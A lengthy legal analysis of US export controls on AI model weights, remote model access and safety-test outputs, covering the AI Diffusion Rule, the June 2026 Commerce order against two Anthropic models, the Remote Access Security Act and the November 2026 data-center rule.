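Section 742.6(a)(13) therefore exempted deemed exports and deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of organizations headquartered in the United States or the 18 listed places. Subsidiaries also qualified if their ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. The exemption applied regardless of the employee's citizenship, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a laboratory headquartered in San Francisco or London could work with controlled weights.

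A Chinese evaluator visiting from an institute in Beijing would not have qualified, because his employer was headquartered in China. Hiring him at the American laboratory for a week would not have changed this, since BIS kept the EAR's existing test for permanent employees, which normally requires a year's employment. The laboratory would have needed a license to give him the weights, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial because the institute was Chinese.

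Evaluators from allied countries were probably in a better position. The regulation specified where the employer had to be headquartered but did not require it to be the laboratory that owned the weights. Read literally, it would have let a permanent employee of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine an American company's weights during a visit. BIS's introduction also supports this reading, referring broadly to "persons employed by entities" in the listed places. But BIS never applied the exemption, so the reading remains untested. A foreign evaluator who was self-employed or on a six-month contract would have had a much weaker claim to the exemption.

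These restrictions on weights affected evaluators only if they needed the weights themselves, for example to retrain a model and see whether that removed its safeguards. The rule put no new restrictions on using a model through an application or a programming interface.

### Why BIS wanted the control

BIS thought that it could keep the most capable models from hostile states by controlling both advanced chips and model weights. A model without trained weights produces meaningless output, while its architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. A state that cannot get thousands of advanced chips cannot train equivalent weights itself. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who uses it through the developer's website.

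Weights, unlike chips, are also easy to copy, so a thief who gets one set can send copies all over the world. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization that gains permanent access to everything an advanced model can do. It also cited US intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies around the world already held the weights of smaller models and could get such models from foreign developers. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. BIS argued that more computation generally produces a better model for a given architecture, and that the number of operations was therefore a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities.

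One weakness of that last argument, which BIS partly acknowledged, is that developers do not keep the architecture fixed. BIS noted that secret improvements in methods let closed developers get more capability from the same computation. As methods improve, models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable. BIS said it would consider better measures if they became available.

BIS did not control open weights, even though published weights are easier to copy than closed weights are to steal. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could study the models' safety, and small companies could build products on them, such as translation tools. BIS also knew of no open model that had reached 10^26 operations, and it considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones.

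The case for controlling only closed weights therefore depended on how far behind the open models were. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If that gap is typical, keeping a closed model's weights from a foreign state delays that state by about half a year, unless the model has a dangerous ability that the open ones lack. Such a delay is a much smaller benefit than permanently denying the state the model, but it may still be useful, for instance if it gives defenders time to fix the security holes that a new model can find.

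### Who objected, and to what

Most of the criticism was about chips. In its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association complained of "onerous licensing requirements" and a major policy change rushed out days before a new president took office. Several prominent technology companies also argued that the rule would hold back American business without addressing the security problem.

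AI developers did not all agree about the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic strongly supported it and urged the new administration to keep and strengthen it.

The Trump administration sided with the critics. Commerce argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. It also thought the rule had damaged relations with the many countries in the middle tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The complaint about tiers could apply to weights as well as chips, since companies from those countries faced a presumption of denial. But none of these objections addresses BIS's argument that stolen weights cannot be recalled.

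### When the rule ended

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it, including the license requirement for weights. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it.

BIS had stopped enforcing the rule but had not removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations, which takes a further rule. Many accounts wrongly say that BIS rescinded the rule that month, including reports at the time from the Star Tribune and the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, and a November 2026 article in the National Law Review. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) more accurately described only an intention to rescind.

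Commerce added to the confusion by releasing two versions of its announcement, one describing the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated". It later confirmed that it had only started the process.

For a while it was unclear whether BIS would rescind the whole rule. BIS said in its spring 2025 regulatory agenda that it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026. The draft dealt with exports of AI chips, and the government withdrew it in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

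Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to look into the May 2025 announcement. Her question concerned the Congressional Review Act, which requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect and gives Congress a period to reject the rule by a special procedure.

GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. But GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

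Commerce had argued that it was only announcing how it would use its enforcement discretion, as agencies often do. GAO replied that Commerce had gone further by suspending the rule's obligations for everyone. It contrasted this with an Education Department grace period for student borrowers. The department held off on penalties, but borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept building up. Under Commerce's policy, companies no longer had to comply with the Diffusion Rule.

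The decision had little visible effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress and did not say whether it would. Nobody started enforcing the rule, but it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in the middle of the year, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm.

For about 18 months after the compliance date, BIS's practice contradicted the written law. A laboratory that gave a visiting Chinese evaluator a copy of covered weights without a license would still have broken the law, even though BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the regulation. BIS would, however, have found it awkward to punish a company for relying on that promise.

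The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed the rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its new rule on remote computing. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the rescission. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that BIS says in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". For advanced chips, BIS went back to the earlier license requirements for certain groups of countries and added five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS did not replace 4E091.

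## Is letting a foreign national use a model an export?

Letting a foreign national use a model is probably not an export, according to advice that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given cloud companies since 2009. A person who types a question into a model and reads the answer is using a service, while the model stays on the developer's servers. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department treated such use as an export and barred every foreign national from two Anthropic models. It dropped the ban after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether the ban was lawful.

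### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS answers companies' questions about the EAR in advisory opinions, which apply the rules to the facts each company describes. Three of these opinions deal with cloud computing, in which customers use someone else's computers over the internet.

The first came from a company that asked about renting out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that this service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore has no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. If a customer abroad exports the results of a computation, the provider is not the exporter.

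BIS added some limits. A provider may be exporting if it sends the customer non-public software, unpublished manuals or advice on how to use the system. So an engineer who coaches a foreign visitor through a laboratory's internal tools may be sharing technology that is subject to the EAR, though most of it will be EAR99 and need no license. The rules against helping with missiles and with chemical or biological weapons also cover services if the provider knows what the customer is doing.

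In January 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when its foreign network administrator sees customers' controlled files while maintaining the servers. It reasoned that the provider does not, because it is not the exporter of those files. The lawyer Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that this gets the concept backwards. He argued that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they are an exporter in the ordinary sense.

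The 2011 opinion offers an AI laboratory little reassurance. *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* (deButts, 2014) explains that the opinion protects a provider only for its customers' files. A foreign employee who opens the provider's own controlled technology may still receive a deemed export, and a laboratory's model weights are its own technology rather than customers' files.

The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is closest to the case of an AI model. A company wanted to let customers run applications on its servers without downloading them. BIS said that a foreign user who sends data to a US server and gets the processed data back has not received an export of software. This applied even when the user was a foreign government and the application was encryption software that the government might have needed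 a license to download.

A chatbot works the same way, since the user sends text to a server and gets text back. But BIS said in 2014 that there "may be export of technology" in such an exchange, even though there is no export of software. When someone runs an accounting program in the cloud, the result is mostly her own data in a new form, but a language model's answer can contain know-how the user never had. This raises the separate question of whether an answer can itself be controlled technology.

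These opinions are about users abroad and a provider's own staff. A foreign visitor who tries a model at a laboratory in California should face no more restrictions than a user abroad, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. Using the model gives her no source code, so it can be a deemed export only if it gives her technology.

The opinions don't bind BIS forever, though. The agency warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and it wrote all three opinions years before anyone sold access to a large language model. They also don't cover the ITAR. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS was then the only major export agency with formal guidance on cloud computing.

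### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Commerce used the EAR's definition of a foreign person, the order barred Anthropic engineers on work visas from using the models, but not those with green cards.

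The government acted after hearing that a tester had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality. It therefore turned both models off for everyone, which Fortune (2026) reported late that night. The order was about foreigners, but the shutdown also cut off every American customer. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

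Commerce had imposed the requirement through an is-informed letter. The department has sent many such letters to American chip and equipment companies, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers, and has sometimes followed them with public rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes this letter's breadth as unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world. Rozenshtein adds that the US government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

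Legion LegalTech, an American company and Anthropic customer that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the US government on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA.

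Commerce relaxed the order three days later. In a June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the list included major American companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick had considered the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models.

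This exemption depended on a person's employer, not their nationality. A Chinese citizen employed by a listed company could use Mythos 5 again, but a British expert visiting the same company for a week could not. The original order still applied to Fable 5.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models. S&P Global (2026) later called the reversal partial, but the wording quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) leaves no restriction in place. Anthropic no longer needed a license for any export, reexport or transfer of either model, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". Legion dropped its suit in July.

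Commerce never conceded that it was wrong about the law. Lutnick wrote in both of his later letters that a license was "no longer" required for deemed exports of the models, which implies that one was required before. Commerce could therefore send the same letter to another company, which would have no court decision to rely on.

### The two legal bases

Bloomberg published the first letter on June 16. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Commerce relied on section 744.22 of the EAR and on section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which is part of ECRA.

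Section 744.22, the military-intelligence control, covers only certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets BIS require a license by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach those countries. Commerce did not specify in the letter which military-intelligence use it had in mind. It is also hard to see why a rule about military intelligence in a few countries should stop a civilian in Canada from using a chatbot.

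Commerce's best answer is probably diversion. If nobody can tell who is using an account in Toronto, it could be a Chinese intelligence officer, so every foreign account carries some risk. Lutnick mentioned diversion in the June 26 letter, which suggests that Commerce reasoned this way. But the same reasoning would justify worldwide controls on almost any useful online product. It also doesn't explain why the order spared American customers, who can share a password as easily as Canadians can.

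Section 4817 looks like a better fit because it covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, and lists a notice to a particular company as an example. But these controls are for technologies that the government has first identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. No one outside the government saw such a process for Fable or Mythos.

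In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, confirmed to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but that BIS doesn't necessarily consult them before it sends an is-informed letter. He may well be right about letters under section 744.22, but section 4817 has its own process, so his explanation doesn't settle whether that section requires a review.

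Both provisions let Commerce require a license for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, but neither changes what those words mean. If a customer who asks Fable a question receives no export, Commerce cannot require a license under either provision, even if it has met all the other conditions.

Commerce could also have tried to enforce ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights, against any Anthropic model above the training threshold. The entry was still law in June 2026, as GAO had confirmed a month earlier. The Harvard Law Review essay dismisses this option too quickly because it assumes that BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, so that no such entry existed.

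BIS would have gained little by doing so, since that entry didn't limit use through an application and exempted American companies' permanent foreign employees, whom the June letter barred. It would also have had to explain why it was enforcing a rule against one company after promising not to enforce it against anyone.

The Treasury Department has broader powers over services. Its Russia sanctions already forbid Americans to provide certain cloud-based services. But Treasury draws those powers from a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which bars the government from restricting "informational materials". A model's answers arguably qualify, as Legion argued in its complaint. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether Commerce can use Treasury's reading of IEEPA to broaden the word "release" in the EAR.

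### Does using a model release it?

Commerce wrote the June 12 letter to cover two kinds of export: sending or taking the models out of the United States, and releasing them to a foreign national. Copying the weights fits both. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

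So the core of the order was fairly sound, at least on the meaning of "export". It could apply to an Anthropic researcher on a work visa who handles the weights directly. But Rozenshtein notes that this part of the order might have been counterproductive, because the company may have needed those researchers to fix the problem that worried the government.

Ordinary users, by contrast, never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. A visitor who asks Fable to summarize a contract learns about the contract and perhaps something about how well Fable summarizes. She doesn't learn how to build Fable, which is the kind of information a release has to reveal.

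The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model picks up many of the first one's abilities. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this to its models. Commerce might argue that if a foreign company can reproduce much of a model just by using it, then letting the company use the model is equivalent to handing the model over.

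This argument has some force for a company that sends millions of carefully chosen questions, but much less for everyone else, because one user's afternoon of questions yields far too little to train a competitor. Even a company that distills a model only imitates it, and still hasn't seen the original model's weights or training methods. A rule built around distillation would limit the number of questions or bar particular developers, whereas the June order also barred tourists asking everyday questions.

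BIS had also considered distillation when it wrote the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule required some developers who trained a model on another model's output to count the operations used to generate that output when determining whether the new model was powerful enough to control. It did not restrict use of the first model. This makes it harder to argue that the EAR had always treated every use of a model as a release.

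The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering a compiled program. A skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct an imperfect version of the source code from the object code. The EAR nonetheless exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, so a company can give a foreign visitor the whole compiled program. If the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make that a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should when the visitor only uses a model and receives no program.

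This analogy is helpful but doesn't settle the question, because BIS wrote an express exclusion for object code and has never written one for AI models. When BIS put model weights on the control list, it classified them as technology, which the deemed-export rule covers. The object-code exclusion also applies only within the United States, so a user in Paris has to rely on the cloud opinions.

BIS's 2016 statement that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release helps Anthropic more directly. A foreign customer might one day extract something valuable from Fable, but BIS's reasoning suggests that nothing has been released until then. Commerce could reply that the customer already has real access to the model. The customer does have real access to the service, but the rule is about technology, and the customer's access to the technology behind the service is still only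 potential.

The same point weakens a theory Rozenshtein raises, that the export is the model's answer, not the model itself. An answer does reach the user, but the June order applied before anyone had asked a question, so it covered answers that did not yet exist. Commerce also did not identify any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Rozenshtein thinks this theory could support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

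Another possible argument for Anthropic was that it had published Fable by making it available to the general public, which took the model out of the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this argument plausible. It looks weaker than the others, because something is published under section 734.7 only if the public can get it and pass it on freely, and Anthropic let people use Fable but kept the weights and code secret.

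These arguments suggest that Commerce could lawfully have restricted copies of the weights but probably not ordinary use of the models. The Harvard Law Review essay largely agrees and calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein is a little more generous, finding the authority plausible on its face but doubting that remote use is an export.

That uncertainty is little help to a company that receives such a letter, because it must comply at once or risk penalties while it contests the order. Anthropic complied within hours despite disagreeing with the order. In practice, Commerce can stop foreign nationals from using a model for at least a few weeks, even on a legal theory that might lose in court.

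### The government's case and the replies

The government's fullest public account came from David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks thought the failure was serious enough to put a working cyberweapon within reach. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

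Anthropic thought the government had greatly exaggerated the problem. It said that the weaknesses found with Fable's help were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic conceded that someone probably would eventually, since no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect. But it argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow failure would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

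Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, to be used after outside experts had assessed a model. Instead, Anthropic received a letter that gave no details of the security concern. The company said the government then provided evidence only verbally.

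Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right about the danger, because the government has not published its assessment. Asked in July whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that there had been a call, but he told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models.

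Kessler addressed whether the order was wise more than whether it was lawful. A foreign national's use of a model can be dangerous without being an export. He spoke of "dissemination of the model", but Anthropic had not disseminated it in the sense that matters most under the EAR, since the weights never left Anthropic's control.

Well before the hearing, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had sent Lutnick 12 questions in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and the tests behind it. They also asked whether other models, including open ones, had the same abilities, whether Commerce had judged them all by one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

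Barring a Chinese user from Fable would achieve little if he could get the same help from a model that anyone can download. If Fable was far ahead of such models, the order might have given defenders some time. Commerce could have made its case much stronger by publishing even a summary of how the models compared.

At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement, and Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to a June 2026 presidential order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

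Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer volunteer. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's dissemination if they don't cooperate. A developer could reasonably take that as a warning that it may receive an is-informed letter if it declines.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of this dispute by giving BIS explicit power over remote use. On January 12, 2026, five months before the order to Anthropic, the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA as a separate activity that BIS can regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

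The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location. The item must be under US jurisdiction, and the Commerce Secretary must have determined that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would still have to write the restrictions, and Commerce would have to keep the relevant congressional committees informed of its plans.

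Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that supporters were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. But the definition is broad enough to cover AI models, and visitors inside the United States. A Chinese expert in a San Francisco office who uses a model running on servers in Oregon is a foreign person using an item over a network from another location. If the servers are in the room with her, the definition doesn't seem to apply. BIS would probably have to address that oddity in its regulations.

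The bill also matters to the argument over existing law. Its Senate sponsors said that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power, as WilmerHale notes. That makes it awkward for BIS to use the power before Congress has acted. A court might not give this much weight, though, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to clarify existing law.

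The Senate has not passed the bill. The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, shows that the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, and WilmerHale confirmed in mid-November that it had not become law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other bills on chip exports to the annual defense bill. If the Remote Access Security Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

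### The November 2026 rule on data centers

BIS also acted on rented chips without waiting for Congress. Companies based in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but for several years they seemed free to rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 adds section 744.24, which blocks much of this renting.

BIS avoided calling the rental an export by attaching the license requirement to the chips sent to the foreign data center. A supplier needs a license to send them if it knows that the center will serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau above the threshold. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. If a data center already has the chips, its operator needs a license before it starts serving such companies on that scale, because BIS treats the change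 of use as an in-country transfer.

This is a stronger legal basis than Commerce had in June, because the EAR already define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use within a foreign country. WilmerHale still doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The firm considers the rule a significant exception to the 2009 cloud opinion to the extent that BIS is regulating the provision of computing power itself.

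BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The standard server version of Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 of these chips. The Vanguard USA quotes an estimate of 750.

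That is a small cluster for frontier AI. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers often used in training, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 760 chips would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control weights. They could still train much smaller models or run a finished model for many customers. WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power as these chips provide in a low-volume order, without a license.

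BIS counts data centers that share their work as a single system, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading the work over several sites. Suppliers have to find out who a data center's customers are. If the center refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a violation. An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as an online shop's ranking software.

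Data centers that already provide this much computing power to companies from D:5 countries have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Some may already have violated export controls. According to the National Law Review, BIS now takes the position that an October 2023 rule covered some of these rentals from the start, although the rule did not expressly mention them. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of the earlier law contestable.

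The rule can also affect an AI laboratory that rents out no chips. According to The Legal 500, BIS counts computing power that a data center provides to an intermediary that trains models for Chinese companies or supplies models to them. If an American laboratory runs its model in a Malaysian data center and sells access to a company in Shenzhen, the computing power used for that customer may count toward the data center's 12 million TPP, even though the customer never rents a chip or receives the weights.

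A short evaluation by a Chinese institute would rarely need close to 760 processors, but if it ran at such a data center, it might count along with the center's other Chinese business. The laboratory can avoid the problem by running the evaluation on servers in the United States, which the rule does not cover.

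## Can the results of a safety test be controlled information?

The results of a safety test can be controlled information even when the model that produced them is not. Similarly, a missile drawing may need an export license for every country, even though the office printer that produced it needs none for most. Before AI companies release a model, they usually test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. If it can, its answers may contain know-how that export law restricts, and letting a foreign evaluator read them may be an export. The test's final score is very unlikely to be controlled.

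### How an uncontrolled model can produce controlled information

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute, a US policy group, argue in the Just Security article *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that a model's answer can be controlled information. The EAR define "technology", and the ITAR define "technical data", by what the information is for, such as designing or producing a listed item. Neither definition depends on who or what created the information. Someone still has to judge each answer separately.

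The institute tested this with an expert who used to analyze which items fall under the ITAR for the State Department. They questioned models from four leading US developers about several kinds of military equipment, using plain questions and not trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model gave information about at least one kind of equipment that would probably count as controlled technical data. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and they did not measure how often the models gave such answers.

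Khawam and Schnabel warn in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026) that a weapons or cyber evaluation "could release controlled information to whoever runs it". Evaluators are more likely than ordinary users to receive such information because they are trying to get it, often from an unreleased model that lacks the public version's safeguards.

This theory is much narrower than the one behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which treated all foreign use of two models as an export. A foreign evaluator who spends a day asking a model about tax law receives no controlled information. If the model then gives her an unpublished method for making a listed item, that one answer may be an export.

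The EAR also don't control everything that a weapons maker would find useful. For most entries, technology is controlled only if it is "required" for the listed item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C can produce a version that runs at 399 MHz, and a manufacturer has to add methods D and E to reach 400. Only D and E are "required", so only they are controlled.

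By the same reasoning, a model's general lesson on laboratory technique is not controlled just because a weapons maker would need it too. The controlled part of an answer may be a single step, even a minor one, since BIS says that technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" counts "regardless of significance".

### Which rules apply to which test

Several sets of rules can apply, and some distinguish between allies and rivals much more than others. The table shows how the rules usually apply to unpublished information that meets the relevant definition.

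| Subject of the test | Main rules | British colleague | Chinese visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry with civilian uses | EAR | Usually no license | License |
| Biological and chemical warfare agents | ITAR | License | License, which the State Department normally refuses |
| Nuclear reactors and fuel | Energy Department's Part 810 | Usually covered by a general authorization | Specific approval |
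| Nuclear weapon design | Atomic Energy Act | Only under an agreement between governments | No practical route |
| Breaking into computers | Mainly the EAR | Usually a license exception | License, unless an exception applies |

Biological tests are the best-documented case. According to *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, entries 1C351 and 1C353 of the control list cover dangerous pathogens and their genetic material, and 1E001 covers the know-how for developing and producing them. The ITAR cover agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, and related technical data.

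*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how these rules complicate ordinary conversations between colleagues. If an American in a Manhattan office shows a Canadian co-worker test prompts that contain controlled biological information, that counts as an export to Canada. The same problem arises if an American contractor sends a testing protocol to a British employee of an AI company, or if a European academic at a US university reads the final report. It can also arise when the team discusses how to fix the weaknesses it found.

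Most of these conversations need no license under the EAR, which let companies share much biological technology freely with members of the Australia Group. The group's 43 members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. They include Canada, Britain and most other US allies, but not China.

The ITAR are much stricter with allies. They have some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents. An AI company would need the State Department's approval to share such information even with a British government scientist. Approval can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish their tests within weeks.

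Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a company then has to delay its product, restrict the test to Americans, or risk breaking the law. Restricting the test excludes many leading biosecurity experts, who are foreign. For example, experts from institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain together found and helped fix a way that AI could defeat the screening of DNA orders. The article doesn't cite any company that cancelled a test or paid a penalty, though, so it is hard to tell how often the rules cause these problems.

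Some safety tests avoid much of this problem by asking a model to engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one, since know-how for harmless organisms is usually not on the control list. But BIS says that different products may share the same "required" technology, so a method that would give a listed organism its controlled properties may still be controlled when used on a harmless one.

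The rules for chemical tests are similar. The EAR cover know-how for producing certain toxins and for building plants that make listed weapons ingredients, and the ITAR cover chemical warfare agents.

Nuclear tests are more complicated because several agencies have jurisdiction. BIS's *Part 734* excludes from the EAR anything that the State Department, the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exclusively controls. The commission mainly regulates reactor equipment and materials, so its rules rarely matter to someone reading test results. The State Department controls technical data on nuclear weapons under the ITAR, and the EAR cover know-how for some equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

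The Energy Department's rules, in Part 810 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover know-how for producing "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. They cover most reactor technology and apply even to sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. A general authorization allows much of this technology to be shared with listed countries, including Britain but not China. Know-how for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel is more sensitive, so sharing it with any country requires specific approval. Part 810 exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research.

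Information about nuclear weapons can also be Restricted Data, a class of secret that Congress created in 1946 and redefined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The class covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, and on producing special nuclear material or using it to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is classified from the moment someone works it out. The act has no exception for data that a private person derives from public sources, or for data that a machine derives.

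The government tried to enforce this idea in 1979, when *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on unclassified sources and interviews, but a federal judge temporarily barred publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether "born secret" is constitutional. A model that assembles a weapon design from scattered public facts would raise much the same question.

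An export license can't give someone access to Restricted Data. That requires a government clearance, so an American employee without one is hardly better off than a foreign visitor. An AI company that is serious about testing its model's knowledge of weapon design needs to do so with the government, in a setting approved for classified work.

Cyber tests mostly come under the EAR's controls on intrusion tools. An answer containing only a working attack program might fall outside them, because entry 4D004 covers the software that generates, delivers or controls such programs, not the programs themselves. A detailed explanation of how to build the program might fall under entry 4E001, which covers know-how. Testing whether a model can break encryption involves separate controls on code-breaking software.

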